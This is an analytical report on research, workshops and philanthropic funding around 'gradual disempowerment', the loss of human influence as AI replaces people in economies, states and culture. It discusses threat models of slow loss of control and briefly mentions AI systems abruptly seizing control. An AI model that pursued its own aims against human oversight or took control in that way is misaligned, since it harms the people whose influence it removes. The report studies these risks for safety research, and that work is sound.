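# Workshops, research groups and funding for research on gradual disempowerment in 2025

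## What gradual disempowerment is, and what counts as money or people moving to it

Gradual disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people in its institutions, without a sudden takeover. Companies, governments and audiences choose AI over people because it does the job better or more cheaply, and after enough of these choices people have little influence over what happens. The idea belongs to the study of existential risk, meaning risks that could kill off humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Most writing on existential risk from AI deals with people who misuse AI, for instance to build a biological weapon, or with AI systems that pursue their own aims and abruptly seize control, but gradual disempowerment requires neither.

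*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, set out the argument at the end of January 2025 and gave the idea the name people now use. Workshops, research posts, grants and fellowships followed. It is hard to establish whether they add up to a real shift of resources, because most of the groups involved already existed and most funders pay for organisations rather than topics.

### The argument in six claims

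In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting an AI system to do what its designers intend. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to economies, states and cultures. A societal system is aligned, in their sense, if it broadly rewards and produces what people want. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The large systems people live in are fairly well aligned today, but nothing guarantees that they stay so.
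2. People keep them aligned in two ways: explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
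5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If misalignment grows in all of them together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, possibly to the point where they cannot secure their own survival. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Taxation shows how people could lose influence over their government without anyone plotting it. Governments today are funded largely by taxes on wages and on what wage earners spend, so even cynical ministers have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Governments also need clerks, police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI companies did most of the work and paid most of the tax, schools would cost the government money without adding much to its revenue, and a general strike would barely reduce that revenue. Elections might continue, but the companies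 could also pay for lobbying and for the media that voters see, and a minister who wanted to slow the change would have to explain how to replace the lost revenue.

Oil states offer a partial precedent. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which draw most of their income from oil and so have less reason to look after their citizens. The paper also claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia. The Saudi case suggests instead that people can live comfortably under a government over which they have little say. The paper proposes taxing AI before governments lose interest in their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues list progressive taxes on AI revenue among their own possible responses. But Kulveit and colleagues also use a state that lives on AI taxes as their example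 of the danger, so presumably much depends on who controls the proceeds.

The argument depends most on the third claim, and someone who grants the other five can still doubt it. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work but still get a lot from their governments, because they vote. A defender can reply that pensioners live among people who still work, fight and administer, so they don't show what would happen in a society where hardly anyone does. Kulveit and colleagues make a related point, that the implicit kind of influence is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen it absent. The defender's reply is fair, but it also means that no historical case can settle the matter.

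80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers, lists other doubts in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*. Advanced AI might help people solve the problem. The loss of influence might be real but fall well short of catastrophe. Some people would consider a future run by benevolent AI good. There may also be no good solutions, which matters a great deal for funding because a donor could accept all six claims and still find nothing to fund. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption, as it has so far.

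Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their suggestions include measuring how much influence people still have, rules that require human oversight, and research on "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping whole networks of people and AI systems answerable to human values. Economists, political scientists and machine learning researchers could each claim to be working on one of these, including many who were already doing the same work in 2023.

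### Where the paper came from and what ICML accepted

The affiliations on the paper show where the work started. Jan Kulveit listed the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) at Charles University in Prague, and 80,000 Hours credits ACS with leading the work. Raymond Douglas listed Telic Research, and Nora Ammann listed the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of speculative science. Deger Turan listed the AI Objectives Institute and the forecasting platform Metaculus, David Krueger listed Mila and the University of Montreal, and David Duvenaud listed the University of Toronto. None of them listed an AI company. Several of these institutions are large and have budgets unrelated to the paper, so an author's employer says little about how much anyone spent on the subject.

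A short version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), appeared in July 2025 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. The title changed because ICML asks position papers to state their position in the title. They must also keep to eight pages and answer serious opposing views in the main text. Reviewers judge mainly whether the position is compelling and deserves more exposure among machine learning researchers, "regardless of whether a reviewer agrees with the position". Acceptance therefore shows that reviewers thought the argument competent and worth discussing, but not that they believed it. It brought no money.

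Press attention has the same limits. By October 2026, the idea had reached national news in the United States with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). The reporter held a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit funded partly by AI safety donors. Grants to Tarbell pay for reporting on AI in general, so they don't count as funding for research on gradual disempowerment, even if one resulting article covers it.

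### How AI safety research is paid for

Outside companies and governments, AI safety research depends on philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder and mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by an online platform for funding public proposals, puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $409 million. That is about 70% of the roughly $566 million total for all funders in the bulletin's main table, even before correcting for money the table counts twice.

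Donors seldom choose projects alone. Some hire advisers such as Longview Philanthropy, which designs giving strategies for wealthy clients and recommends grants to them. Others put money into a pooled fund and let its managers decide. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a panel of part-time evaluators scores applications, and the fund then recommends grants to donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. On Manifund, donors can also give a budget to "regrantors", individuals who use their own judgement to choose grants.

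One way researchers can get this money is through a call for proposals, a funder's public invitation to apply for money on stated subjects. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, for example, invited 300-word expressions of interest until 15 April 2025 and listed expected spending of roughly $40 million over five months. A call is unusually good evidence of a funder's priorities because it shows what work the funder wants to support. It is weaker evidence of spending, because the sum is a forecast and applications may be few or weak.

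Another is general support, a grant to an organisation as a whole. In Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, every listed purpose begins with "General support", sometimes followed by the name of a team or researcher, and none mentions gradual disempowerment. Researchers like general support because they can change direction as their work develops. But it makes funding for a particular topic harder to trace, because the grant record doesn't show how the organisation used the money. That information has to come from staff lists, publications and accounts.

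The name of the payee can also be misleading. Many small projects are not charities and cannot easily receive donations, so an established charity, called a fiscal sponsor, takes the money on their behalf. ACS receives its SFF money through Epistea, a Czech association, which in 2025 also received money for two other projects, Live Theory and Amplifying AI Safety. The list shows a total of $864,000 for Epistea, but only $706,000 of that was recommended for ACS.

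Fellowships fund individuals, usually for a few months and under a mentor. The best known in the field is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). A general support grant to the programme tends to cover its costs, so a fellow who spends a summer on gradual disempowerment may not appear in any list of grants, and the evidence has to come from the fellow's own work. Posts and fellowships differ too much in length to compare by headcount, so the estimate of people uses full-time equivalents.

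### Direct, adjacent and broad work

Work counts as direct if its own description names gradual disempowerment or states the same problem in other words. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* is a clear example. A MATS scholar wrote it in the summer of 2025, with Duvenaud, Douglas, Krueger and Kulveit as mentors. One of its questions is how the number of AI agents, and how much their alignment varies, might determine whether humans keep stable influence or face runaway disempowerment.

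Adjacent work studies part of the problem under another name, such as institutions after AGI (AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do) or systems of many AI agents. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) is adjacent. It studies disempowerment in people's actual use of AI models and explains how this "situational" kind might contribute to the larger process, but it describes the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent, structural and pervasive than its own subject. A study does not count as direct work just because one passage relates it to gradual disempowerment.

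Broad work covers AI and democracy, jobs or concentrated power, and would exist even if nobody had thought of gradual disempowerment. One example is the AI & Democracy Foundation, for which SFF recommended $195,000 in 2025. Broad work may well help more with the problem than some of the direct work does, but it isn't evidence that anyone changed what they fund or work on because of the new idea.

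The line between direct and broad research is blurred for work on concentrated power. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* lists as an open question how much deliberate power grabs matter compared with gradual disempowerment and the "intelligence curse", the idea that states and companies stop investing in people once AI does the work. The intelligence curse is close to the tax example above, so research on it counts as direct. Research on how a general or a chief executive might use AI to stage a coup counts as broad. A project that covers both needs to be split between the categories, or counted as broad if its records don't allow a split.

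Some funded work is about gradual disempowerment but isn't research. In August 2025, a regrantor on Manifund gave $85,000 towards a cautionary feature film on the subject. By its description, the film is direct work, so the grant does not belong in a total for research. The grant is about what one junior researcher might cost for a year, so including it would noticeably distort the total for such a small field. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that probably around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and tens on each of many other risks. Counting a dozen people more or fewer would change the answer for gradual disempowerment but hardly affect the total for alignment as a whole.

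### Announced, recommended, pledged and paid

A press release can come at any stage of funding. Announced money is what a funder says it intends to spend. Recommended money has a named recipient, but the donor still needs to complete the grant. Pledged money has been promised, often with conditions, and paid money has reached the recipient.

The stages matter because some money that is announced or recommended is never paid. According to Manifund, the Navigation Fund at one point announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the spending seems never to have happened, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website. Recommendations are firmer than announcements, but SFF warns that some may never become grants if they prove too difficult or slow for Tallinn to finalise. In October 2026, SFF publicly withdrew a recommendation after an early part of the money had already been paid.

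SFF recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, but less than a fifth of that had reached recipients when the fund published its breakdown. This $6.15 million went out through quick early awards that SFF calls speculation grants. Another $9.71 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give, at a set ratio. The remaining $18.47 million awaited distribution.

The entry for ACS has all three parts. Of the $706,000 recommended, $30,000 had already come as a speculation grant, $306,000 was a matching pledge, and the remaining $370,000 had no matching condition. The pledge added $1.50 for each dollar ACS raised from others by 31 December 2025, so ACS had to raise $204,000 to claim it in full. Depending on its fundraising, the entry could therefore mean anything from $400,000 to $706,000 from Tallinn. If ACS claimed the full pledge, it would also receive the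 $204,000 from other donors, who may publish grant lists of their own.

### Counting the same money twice

A donor, fund, platform and recipient can each accurately report the same dollar, so adding their totals can count it more than once. The fund AISTOF, which makes quick grants for time-sensitive gaps, gave $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025. Manifund's own total for the year is about $5.9 million, so adding the two funders' totals may double-count as much as 30% of Manifund's. Manifund warns its readers about this overlap, and about a similar one between Coefficient Giving and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. In 2025, Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million to cover three years, and in 2026 BlueDot began making grants to individuals at scale. Spread evenly, Coefficient's grant comes to about $8.5 million a year, so counting the whole sum in 2025 triples its contribution to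 that year's total.

Recipients' announcements can also lead to double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) gives the commitments that one research organisation secured in 2025 and names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the supporters. These funders include what they give to FAR.AI in their own totals. Pooled public funds raise the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute describes its Alignment Project as a £27 million programme with 60 grant recipients, but a good part of the backing comes from companies and foundations that report their own figures for the year. The same money could therefore be counted in the accounts of a backer, the programme and a university.

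This report counts each grant once, under the group or person who does the work, at the furthest stage that the records support. A fund's total is used to check for missing grants but isn't added to the sum.

### What changed, and whether the paper can have caused it

Every figure for 2025 needs a baseline from before 2025 to show whether the priority is new. Searching for the phrase "gradual disempowerment" won't provide one, because the idea is older than the phrase. Eisenpress (2024) used almost the same words in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, published on the Future of Life Institute's website. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a slow loss of control in an essay called "What failure looks like", and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has distinguished decisive AI catastrophes from ones that accumulate. A search for the phrase that begins in January 2025 will show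 an enormous rise from almost nothing, but much of that rise will come from people adopting a new term for existing ideas.

Measuring how much money or how many people moved to gradual disempowerment in 2025 requires comparing the work done in 2024 and 2025, whatever it was called. A hypothetical group of five researchers spent $500,000 in 2024 on cooperation among AI agents. In 2025 it has $600,000, the same five people and a new web page headed "Gradual disempowerment". Counting by label would show an increase from zero to $600,000 and five people. If the group's projects are the same as before, the true increase is at most $100,000, and nobody has moved. If three of the five have dropped their old projects to measure how far ministries depend on AI advice, three people have moved, even if the budget is flat. For general support grants, only the share that pays for work on the topic counts.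 If nobody has published that share, the full grant is only an upper limit.

A call for proposals that a funder wrote before the paper appeared cannot be a response to it, however well the subjects match. Calls also take time to prepare. Open Philanthropy drew up its list of research areas with technical advisers before inviting applications, and the deadline was in mid-April 2025, so a paper from the end of January had little time to shape that list. A call from the first weeks after the paper therefore needs some positive sign of influence, such as a citation or a passage that states the problem in recognisable terms. The same goes for a grant decided in spring on an application from the previous autumn, or for a researcher who took up a post in March after accepting it in December. A later date makes influence more plausible but doesn't prove it, because AI was improving fast in 2025 and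 gave people plenty of other reasons to worry about jobs, governments and who would end up in charge.

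## The workshops on society after AGI

Less than six months after *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, four of its six authors held a one-day workshop in Vancouver on what society could look like after AGI. A second workshop followed in San Diego in December 2025, and the organisers announced a third for Berkeley in May 2026. Two of the three titles included the term "civilizational equilibria", which refers to stable arrangements of economy, state and culture that no major actor has a reason or the power to upset. The organisers wanted to know whether any such arrangement would be good for people.

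| | July 2025 | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria | Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance | Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria |
| Date | 14 July | 3 December | 23 and 24 May |
| Place | Vancouver | San Diego | Lighthaven, Berkeley |
| Conference nearby | ICML | NeurIPS | None |
| Admission | Expression of interest | Free, by application and invitation | Expression of interest |
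| Programme | 13 talks given | 9 talks in the draft programme | 10 speakers announced |

### Separate events near the big conferences

None of the three was an official conference workshop. Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues (2025) said so about the December event in their announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, and told applicants that they didn't need to register for NeurIPS, the large machine learning conference that opened nearby that week.

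The July workshop was almost certainly a satellite event of ICML, timed for people who were coming to Vancouver anyway. It took place on 14 July, before the main ICML sessions, which were scheduled for 15 to 17 July. The official ICML workshops were on 18 and 19 July, including one on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment on the 18th. People who attended the July event nevertheless associated it with ICML. Rylan Schaeffer, a machine learning researcher who was there, headed his notes "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025".

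A satellite event is evidence of its organisers' effort, since they had to find a room and enough interested people. It doesn't show that a conference committee picked the subject over competing proposals, as an official slot would have.

*Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) lists Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit as the organisers of the July workshop. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, the institute, a University of Toronto centre where Duvenaud holds a chair, supported the event. The article gives no amount, and neither it nor the organisers' summary includes an attendance figure. Stephen Casper of MIT and Maria Kostylew signed the announcement of the December workshop with Duvenaud, Douglas and Kulveit. Admission was free, and the announcement names no sponsor.

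### Can good values compete?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, gave the opening keynote in July. He gave a longer version in San Francisco that month, which he published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025). Carlsmith argued that winning a competition takes power, which isn't the same thing as goodness. If people can repeatedly improve their chances by trading a little goodness for a little power, a future with a lot of competition may end up with little goodness. By goodness he means things like consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak.

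Carlsmith first sets aside two versions of the problem that he considers less fundamental. One is whether human workers can compete with machines. He thinks that in the long run they can't, at almost any job, and that people who expect a lasting market for human priests and poets are assuming that humans will still have the money to pay them. But workers can serve values other than their own. A parent who hires a security guard directs the guard's labour for the sake of a child. AI systems could likewise earn money and fight wars on behalf of people, who would then spend the proceeds on whatever they care about. The other version is technical alignment, the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue good values. Carlsmith assumes it is solved and asks whether good values would still be at a disadvantage because of what they are.

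Carlsmith suggests that this is the cleanest way to frame the worry behind papers like *Gradual Disempowerment*, namely that some harms of competition remain even after technical alignment works. The fit is only partial, because in the security guard picture people contribute no labour but keep their influence, since they still own things and somebody enforces their ownership. *Gradual Disempowerment* is roughly about whether anybody would keep enforcing it. Carlsmith calls the picture alien and uses it to isolate a question about the very long term, so his keynote starts after gradual disempowerment would already have happened or been avoided.

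Carlsmith then distinguishes two kinds of bad competition. One is negative-sum, which means that every participant does worse than they could have. In an arms race, for example, both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else, so both have a reason to coordinate. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about these cases, partly because better technology may help rivals make commitments they can't back out of.

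The harder kind involves what Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals, so their values put them at no disadvantage. For example, a utilitarian competing with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips can gather resources in exactly the same way as the AI, and the two differ only in what they finally do with them.

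Carlsmith's counterexample is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning up a galaxy lets an agent reach the next one 1% faster. The utilitarian and the paperclip maker won't do it, because both want to use the galaxy for something, but the locusts will. If that advantage compounded, so that locust holdings grew 1% more than everyone else's in each of 500 rounds, the locusts would finish with about 145 times as much as a rival that started with the same amount. A treaty won't help, since the locusts are already getting what they want.

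Locusts are the starkest case, but there are others. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal. The most efficient way to run an economy may involve suffering that they won't tolerate, or they may have to spend resources protecting frail human bodies. Agents that don't stop to reflect may also move faster than agents that do, even if they make mistakes by their own standards.

The obvious remedy is to stop locust-like agents from arising or growing, but that takes a lot of control, which Carlsmith also finds frightening. Authorities powerful enough to police what anybody may value, build or settle could become totalitarian, or just incompetent and stagnant. He still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of such constraint, at least against locusts.

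How much this matters depends on facts nobody knows. If everyone can reach the same top speed in space, and defenders beat attackers, wasteful growth may gain the locusts very little. A locust world might also be less empty than it sounds, because locusts have to build spaceships and solve new problems, and they would be conscious if every sufficiently capable mind is. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that doing nothing about locusts would lose around 20% of the future's expected value, an enormous loss in absolute terms, and that precautions would matter more if attackers have the advantage.

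### Does competition make states treat people worse?

Morgan MacInnes, from the University of Toronto's political science department, presented joint work with Allan Dafoe that applied the same worry to existing states. As Schaeffer recorded the argument, a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes with other societies. Over time, competition therefore selects among institutions, and it may favour some that are bad for the people living under them. A technology that looks harmless can lower welfare if it gives an advantage to states that limit their citizens' welfare.

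Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes or is clearly wrong". This seems a bit harsh, because although the individual steps are close to platitudes, the conclusion that things can go badly without anyone intending harm or misusing the technology isn't. The argument needs evidence about how strong the selection is. Institutions that are good for people have sometimes been competitive too. States with mass armies, for example, had a reason to keep ordinary men healthy and literate. An army of drones would remove that reason, which is presumably why the history matters for AI.

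Liam Patell of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, spoke next and disagreed. He used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones get copied. He argued that if only two states compete, there is an equilibrium in which both maintain their citizens' welfare.

A standard repeated game helps illustrate why the number of states could matter. Suppose two states can each spend a sum on their citizens or on weapons. If one switches to weapons, it gets ahead for a while, but if both switch, neither is ahead and both populations are poorer. When each state expects the other to match any switch, neither gains much by switching first. With twenty states, it's harder to notice who switched first and to agree on a response, and any one state can prompt the rest to switch.

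This kind of result is weaker than it may sound, because both states arming forever is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the existence of a good equilibrium doesn't tell us which one real states would end up in. The result also covers only two states. That might be a tolerable approximation if the United States and China are so far ahead in AI that nobody else matters, but companies compete as well, and so do countries that buy AI from the leaders. Patell's reply narrows the conditions under which MacInnes's conclusion holds, but it doesn't refute the claim that strong enough competition can erode welfare.

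The Schwartz Reisman Institute singled out this exchange as an example of open debate. The recordings of the two talks last 13 and 6 minutes.

### What else July covered

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher, gave the other keynote. He expects future beings to differ enormously in intelligence and power, so he thinks people should aim for healthy unequal relationships, like those between parents and children, rather than hope for equality. An audience member asked where the love and care would come from. According to Schaeffer's notes, Ngo replied that an earlier version of his view had been a kind of aristocracy in which only the wishes of the more capable counted, and that much work remained to fit modern egalitarianism into it. The analogy is weak on this point because parents evolved to care for their children, and nothing comparable guarantees that AI systems would care for people.

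Other speakers had more practical proposals. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research nonprofit Transluce, wanted to fill the internet with examples of AI systems acting on decent values, so that language models trained on web text would learn those values by default. Fazl Barez of Oxford asked which AI capabilities help governments and which help citizens. He worried about systems that take in huge amounts of data, make decisions without a person involved, give no reasons anybody can check, and act too fast for democratic oversight. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation suggested AI delegates that could represent people in large-scale decisions.

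Tianyi Alex Qiu of Peking University presented data on a mechanism close to the cultural part of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Language models learn from what people write, people read and imitate what the models write, and later models learn from that. Qiu studied whether this loop can lock in particular beliefs or values. Kirthana Singh Khurana, a legal scholar at the University of British Columbia, compared AI systems with corporations, which societies have tried for centuries to keep in line with the public good. An audience member proposed studying how companies drift from what their shareholders want and what has countered that drift.

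Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust, which works on the economic effects of AI, sorted possible futures by whether AI supplements or replaces human labour and by how widely available AI is. Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute argued that aligning AI systems also requires changing the institutions that build and use them. Casper discussed powerful models that anybody can download. Beatrice Erkers of Existential Hope described two futures, one in which people coordinate to build AI tools instead of autonomous agents and one that relies on decentralised technology.

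This was a lot for one day. The 13 recordings come to 127 minutes, and the two keynotes take up 52 of them. The other eleven speakers averaged just under seven minutes each, enough to state a thesis but not really to defend it. The organisers also planned discussion of five questions, including whether aligning individual AIs to individual people would be enough to solve global coordination problems, and what evidence could show which future we're heading for. *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the July announcement, called these questions empirical, though most of them seem hard to answer with evidence.

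### Duvenaud's verdict on his own workshop

A month later, Duvenaud (2025) wrote in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI. He didn't think doom was obvious, but the best plan he knew of was still basically "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

That plan is roughly the security guard picture from Carlsmith's keynote, with "hope" in place of an argument. Duvenaud co-wrote the paper and wants to build a research field around it, so he has an interest in saying that the problem is far from solved. But he had just brought together people chosen for their interest in the question, and it would have been more flattering to report that they had made progress.

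He had hoped the workshop would show people how little of a plan there is, but feared it would instead look as though experts were calmly handling the situation. He doubted that a conference about having no plan would be productive or get much attention, and asked readers for ideas. The Schwartz Reisman Institute quoted his fear near the top of its article, then reported in much the calm tone he had feared that the workshop had "underscored the value of convening diverse perspectives".

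He also regretted that he and the other organisers had not pushed speakers to state more precise hypotheses about the future, even implausible ones. He thought that experts may avoid speculating because it looks amateurish, and that more speculation would have shown outsiders how undeveloped the thinking is. In the summer of 2025 the field had enough people for a good day of talks, but one of its founders could not name a worked-out proposal that he found plausible.

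### December 2025: closer to the paper's subject

The organisers of the San Diego workshop assumed that AI will eventually be transformative and that people will be able to control or align it, then asked what comes next in economics, culture and governance. The assumption of control rules out a sudden takeover by AI, so the remaining problems are largely those discussed in *Gradual Disempowerment*. One of the listed questions was how people could stay involved in governance when the machine alternative is more efficient and better. Not all attendees accepted the assumptions. Some thought alignment would be easy and wanted to work on the remaining problems, while others thought it would be hard and hoped that discussing the aftermath would persuade people to halt AGI altogether.

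The draft programme was also closer to the paper's subject than July's. Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind was to speak on resisting disempowerment, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon on "Taking post-AGI human power seriously", and Deger Turan, one of the paper's authors, on "Concrete Mechanisms for Slow Loss of Control". No July title mentioned disempowerment or loss of control. Turan's title sounds like a response to Duvenaud's complaint about imprecise hypotheses, though we can't tell from it how concrete the mechanisms were.

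Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra returned to Carlsmith's question. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop, San Diego, December 2025*, he divided AI futures into "monotheism", where one AI improves itself until it far outclasses everything else, and "polytheism", where many AIs compete. He considered whether human values could survive under polytheism. He was more hopeful than Carlsmith because many human values look convergent. Other animals share them, which suggests that competition can produce them as well as destroy them. Millidge later reposted the talk on his blog as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026).

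A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values* objected that competition probably won't lead to friendship, love, play and democracy once AGI exists, because AI systems can merge and copy themselves. The objection seems strong. Animals that play and form friendships can't duplicate their minds, and most of them have to raise slow-growing young among others of roughly equal strength. If those conditions explain why the values evolved, the animal evidence is a poor guide to AI systems that face none of them. Millidge's point is still evidence against the idea that competition always erodes values, but extending it to the polytheistic future would require an argument about copying and merging.

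The economic talks dealt with how people would live without wages. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, warned against thinking only about lower costs, because the price of one thing relative to others is what matters. A person could have access to very cheap software and still be unable to afford land. Yelizarova spoke on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, and stressed how expensive a global version would be. Ten dollars a day for eight billion people comes to about $29 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of current world output.

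An economy run by advanced AI might grow so large that the cost of these payments became a small share of it. But the payments would have to start either before the growth, when they are nearly unaffordable, or after it, when the people who need them have lost most of their bargaining power. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes the same problem with taxation, where citizens provide money rather than ask for it.

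The other announced talks were by Alex Tamkin of Anthropic on automation and augmentation, Anders Sandberg on "Cyborg Leviathans and Human Niche Construction", and Ivan Vendrov of Midjourney on cooperation as an alternative to superintelligence. The organisers also set aside time for small-group discussions and one-to-one conversations.

Afterwards, one of the organisers thought that people still had no good answers but were starting to agree on useful ways to approach the problem. An attendee wrote that there had been fairly little specific, technical discussion of economics and politics after AGI, mostly because it is nobody's job to think about these subjects.

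### May 2026: two days in Berkeley

The organisers planned the third workshop for two days instead of one, with no machine learning conference nearby. They chose Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley run by the team behind LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of existential risk from AI takes place. Attendees would have to travel for the workshop itself or already live nearby. Many of them do live nearby, so the longer, standalone format isn't clear proof of growing demand.

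*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the announcement of the May workshop, listed three themes. The first, political economy, covered how political systems could adapt once humans are no longer necessary, and whether any equilibrium preserves human values that don't help anyone compete. The second, the role of AI, covered how AI systems might see themselves and what happens if they become independent economic actors. The third, cultural and moral change, included where the values of AI systems will come from.

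The organisers announced talk titles without abstracts. Christiano, whose 2019 essay described a slow loss of control, was scheduled to speak on "A typical, reasonably-good future". If he described such a future in detail, he would be offering the kind of account Duvenaud had found missing the previous summer. David Krueger, another author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, was scheduled to speak on "The Mechanics of Pausing AGI", which hardly fits the December workshop's premise that AGI arrives and people control it.

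Seb Krier's title was "Coasian Bargaining at Scale". The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can settle many conflicts by bargaining if ownership is clear and bargaining is cheap. For instance, a factory can pay its neighbours to put up with noise, or they can pay it to be quiet. With thousands of neighbours, the negotiations usually cost too much, but AI agents that negotiate for people could lower the cost. However, bargaining helps people who have something to offer. Under gradual disempowerment, it could make dealings among property owners much smoother while doing very little for somebody who owns nothing and whose labour is worthless.

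Andrew Critch's "Schelling Goodness" draws on Thomas Schelling's work on how people settle on the same choice without communicating, as when two friends who lose each other in a city both go to the main station. The theme of cultural and moral change included a question about convergent notions of goodness, which continues the disagreement over Millidge's keynote. The others listed were Samuel Hammond on statecraft, David Dalrymple on "The Flourishing Coalition", Michael Muthukrishna on cultural evolution and alignment, Sean Lavelle on military instability, Anton Leicht on "The Permanent Periphery", and Ajeya Cotra, who was tentative and had no topic yet.

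### Who came back, and who does this for a living

The July talks, the December draft programme and the May announcement list 31 speakers, of whom only Yelizarova appears twice. Casper spoke in July and helped organise the December workshop. Cotra was on a provisional list for December, was not in the draft programme, and was listed as tentative for May. The provisional lists changed quite a lot. Of the twelve people Duvenaud named for December in his July summary, four were no longer listed by the end of October, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

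The organisers provide the continuity between the workshops. *Gradual Disempowerment* has six authors, and all of them have taken part in at least one workshop, Ammann, Douglas, Duvenaud and Kulveit as organisers and Turan and Krueger as speakers. The workshops are therefore one of the clearest cases of something the six started after publishing the paper, but they don't show that people unconnected with it have taken up the idea.

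Almost all the speakers changed from one workshop to the next, perhaps because the organisers wanted new perspectives each time. But a field with many committed researchers would probably also have people coming back to report what they had done since the last meeting, and the programmes include little of that. Instead, each workshop brought in new people to explain what their existing work implied for the period after AGI.

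The workshops had few economists or political scientists, although their subject is mostly economies and states. The July workshop had MacInnes from political science and Khurana from law, but no academic economist. The December workshop had Korinek, an economist, and Gabriel, a political philosopher. For May, the organisers announced Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, and Muthukrishna, who studies how cultures evolve. Most of the others came from AI research, AI companies, philosophy or AI policy organisations.

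Nobody on the July or December programme had a listed position devoted to gradual disempowerment. Turan ran a forecasting platform, Gabriel and Tamkin worked at AI companies, and Kasirzadeh held a university post. Yelizarova's job was perhaps the closest, but it focused on economic disruption from AI, which is only part of the problem. A professor may spend most of a year on something that no staff page mentions, but the affiliations fit the attendee's complaint that the subject is nobody's job. A speaker who prepares a talk for a week and attends for a day spends about 3% of a working year on it, so the workshops themselves account for very little work.

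### Reading groups and similar-sounding events

There is little evidence that people outside the authors' circle organised anything on gradual disempowerment. One group that did was BD AGI Social Impacts, a monthly online discussion group of professionals. For its second session, *Post-AGI Social Impacts #002*, the hosts assigned *Gradual Disempowerment* as reading and planned to discuss how disempowerment in one sector reinforces it in others and what might preserve human agency. Fourteen people attended. The event page has no date, but the session must have taken place after the paper came out.

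The hosts put "gradual disempowerment" in the title of the discussion, which the organisers of the three workshops never did, so a count of events using the term would include it as independent uptake. The uptake was very small. Even if every participant had spent a full working day on the paper and the discussion, the total would be under three weeks of one person's work. Still, the paper was readable enough for a mixed group, including people from outside AI research, to use it as a starting point.

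Several events in 2026 had similar names but different subjects. The *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop*, held on 26 April 2026, had different organisers and was an official workshop at ICLR, another of the main machine learning conferences. According to P-AGI, it was about how to do research that stays relevant once AGI exists, including what happens to scientific discovery when machines generate the knowledge and how people can oversee automated science. Its subject overlaps with gradual disempowerment where human scientists lose their role, but most of it is about the future of science.

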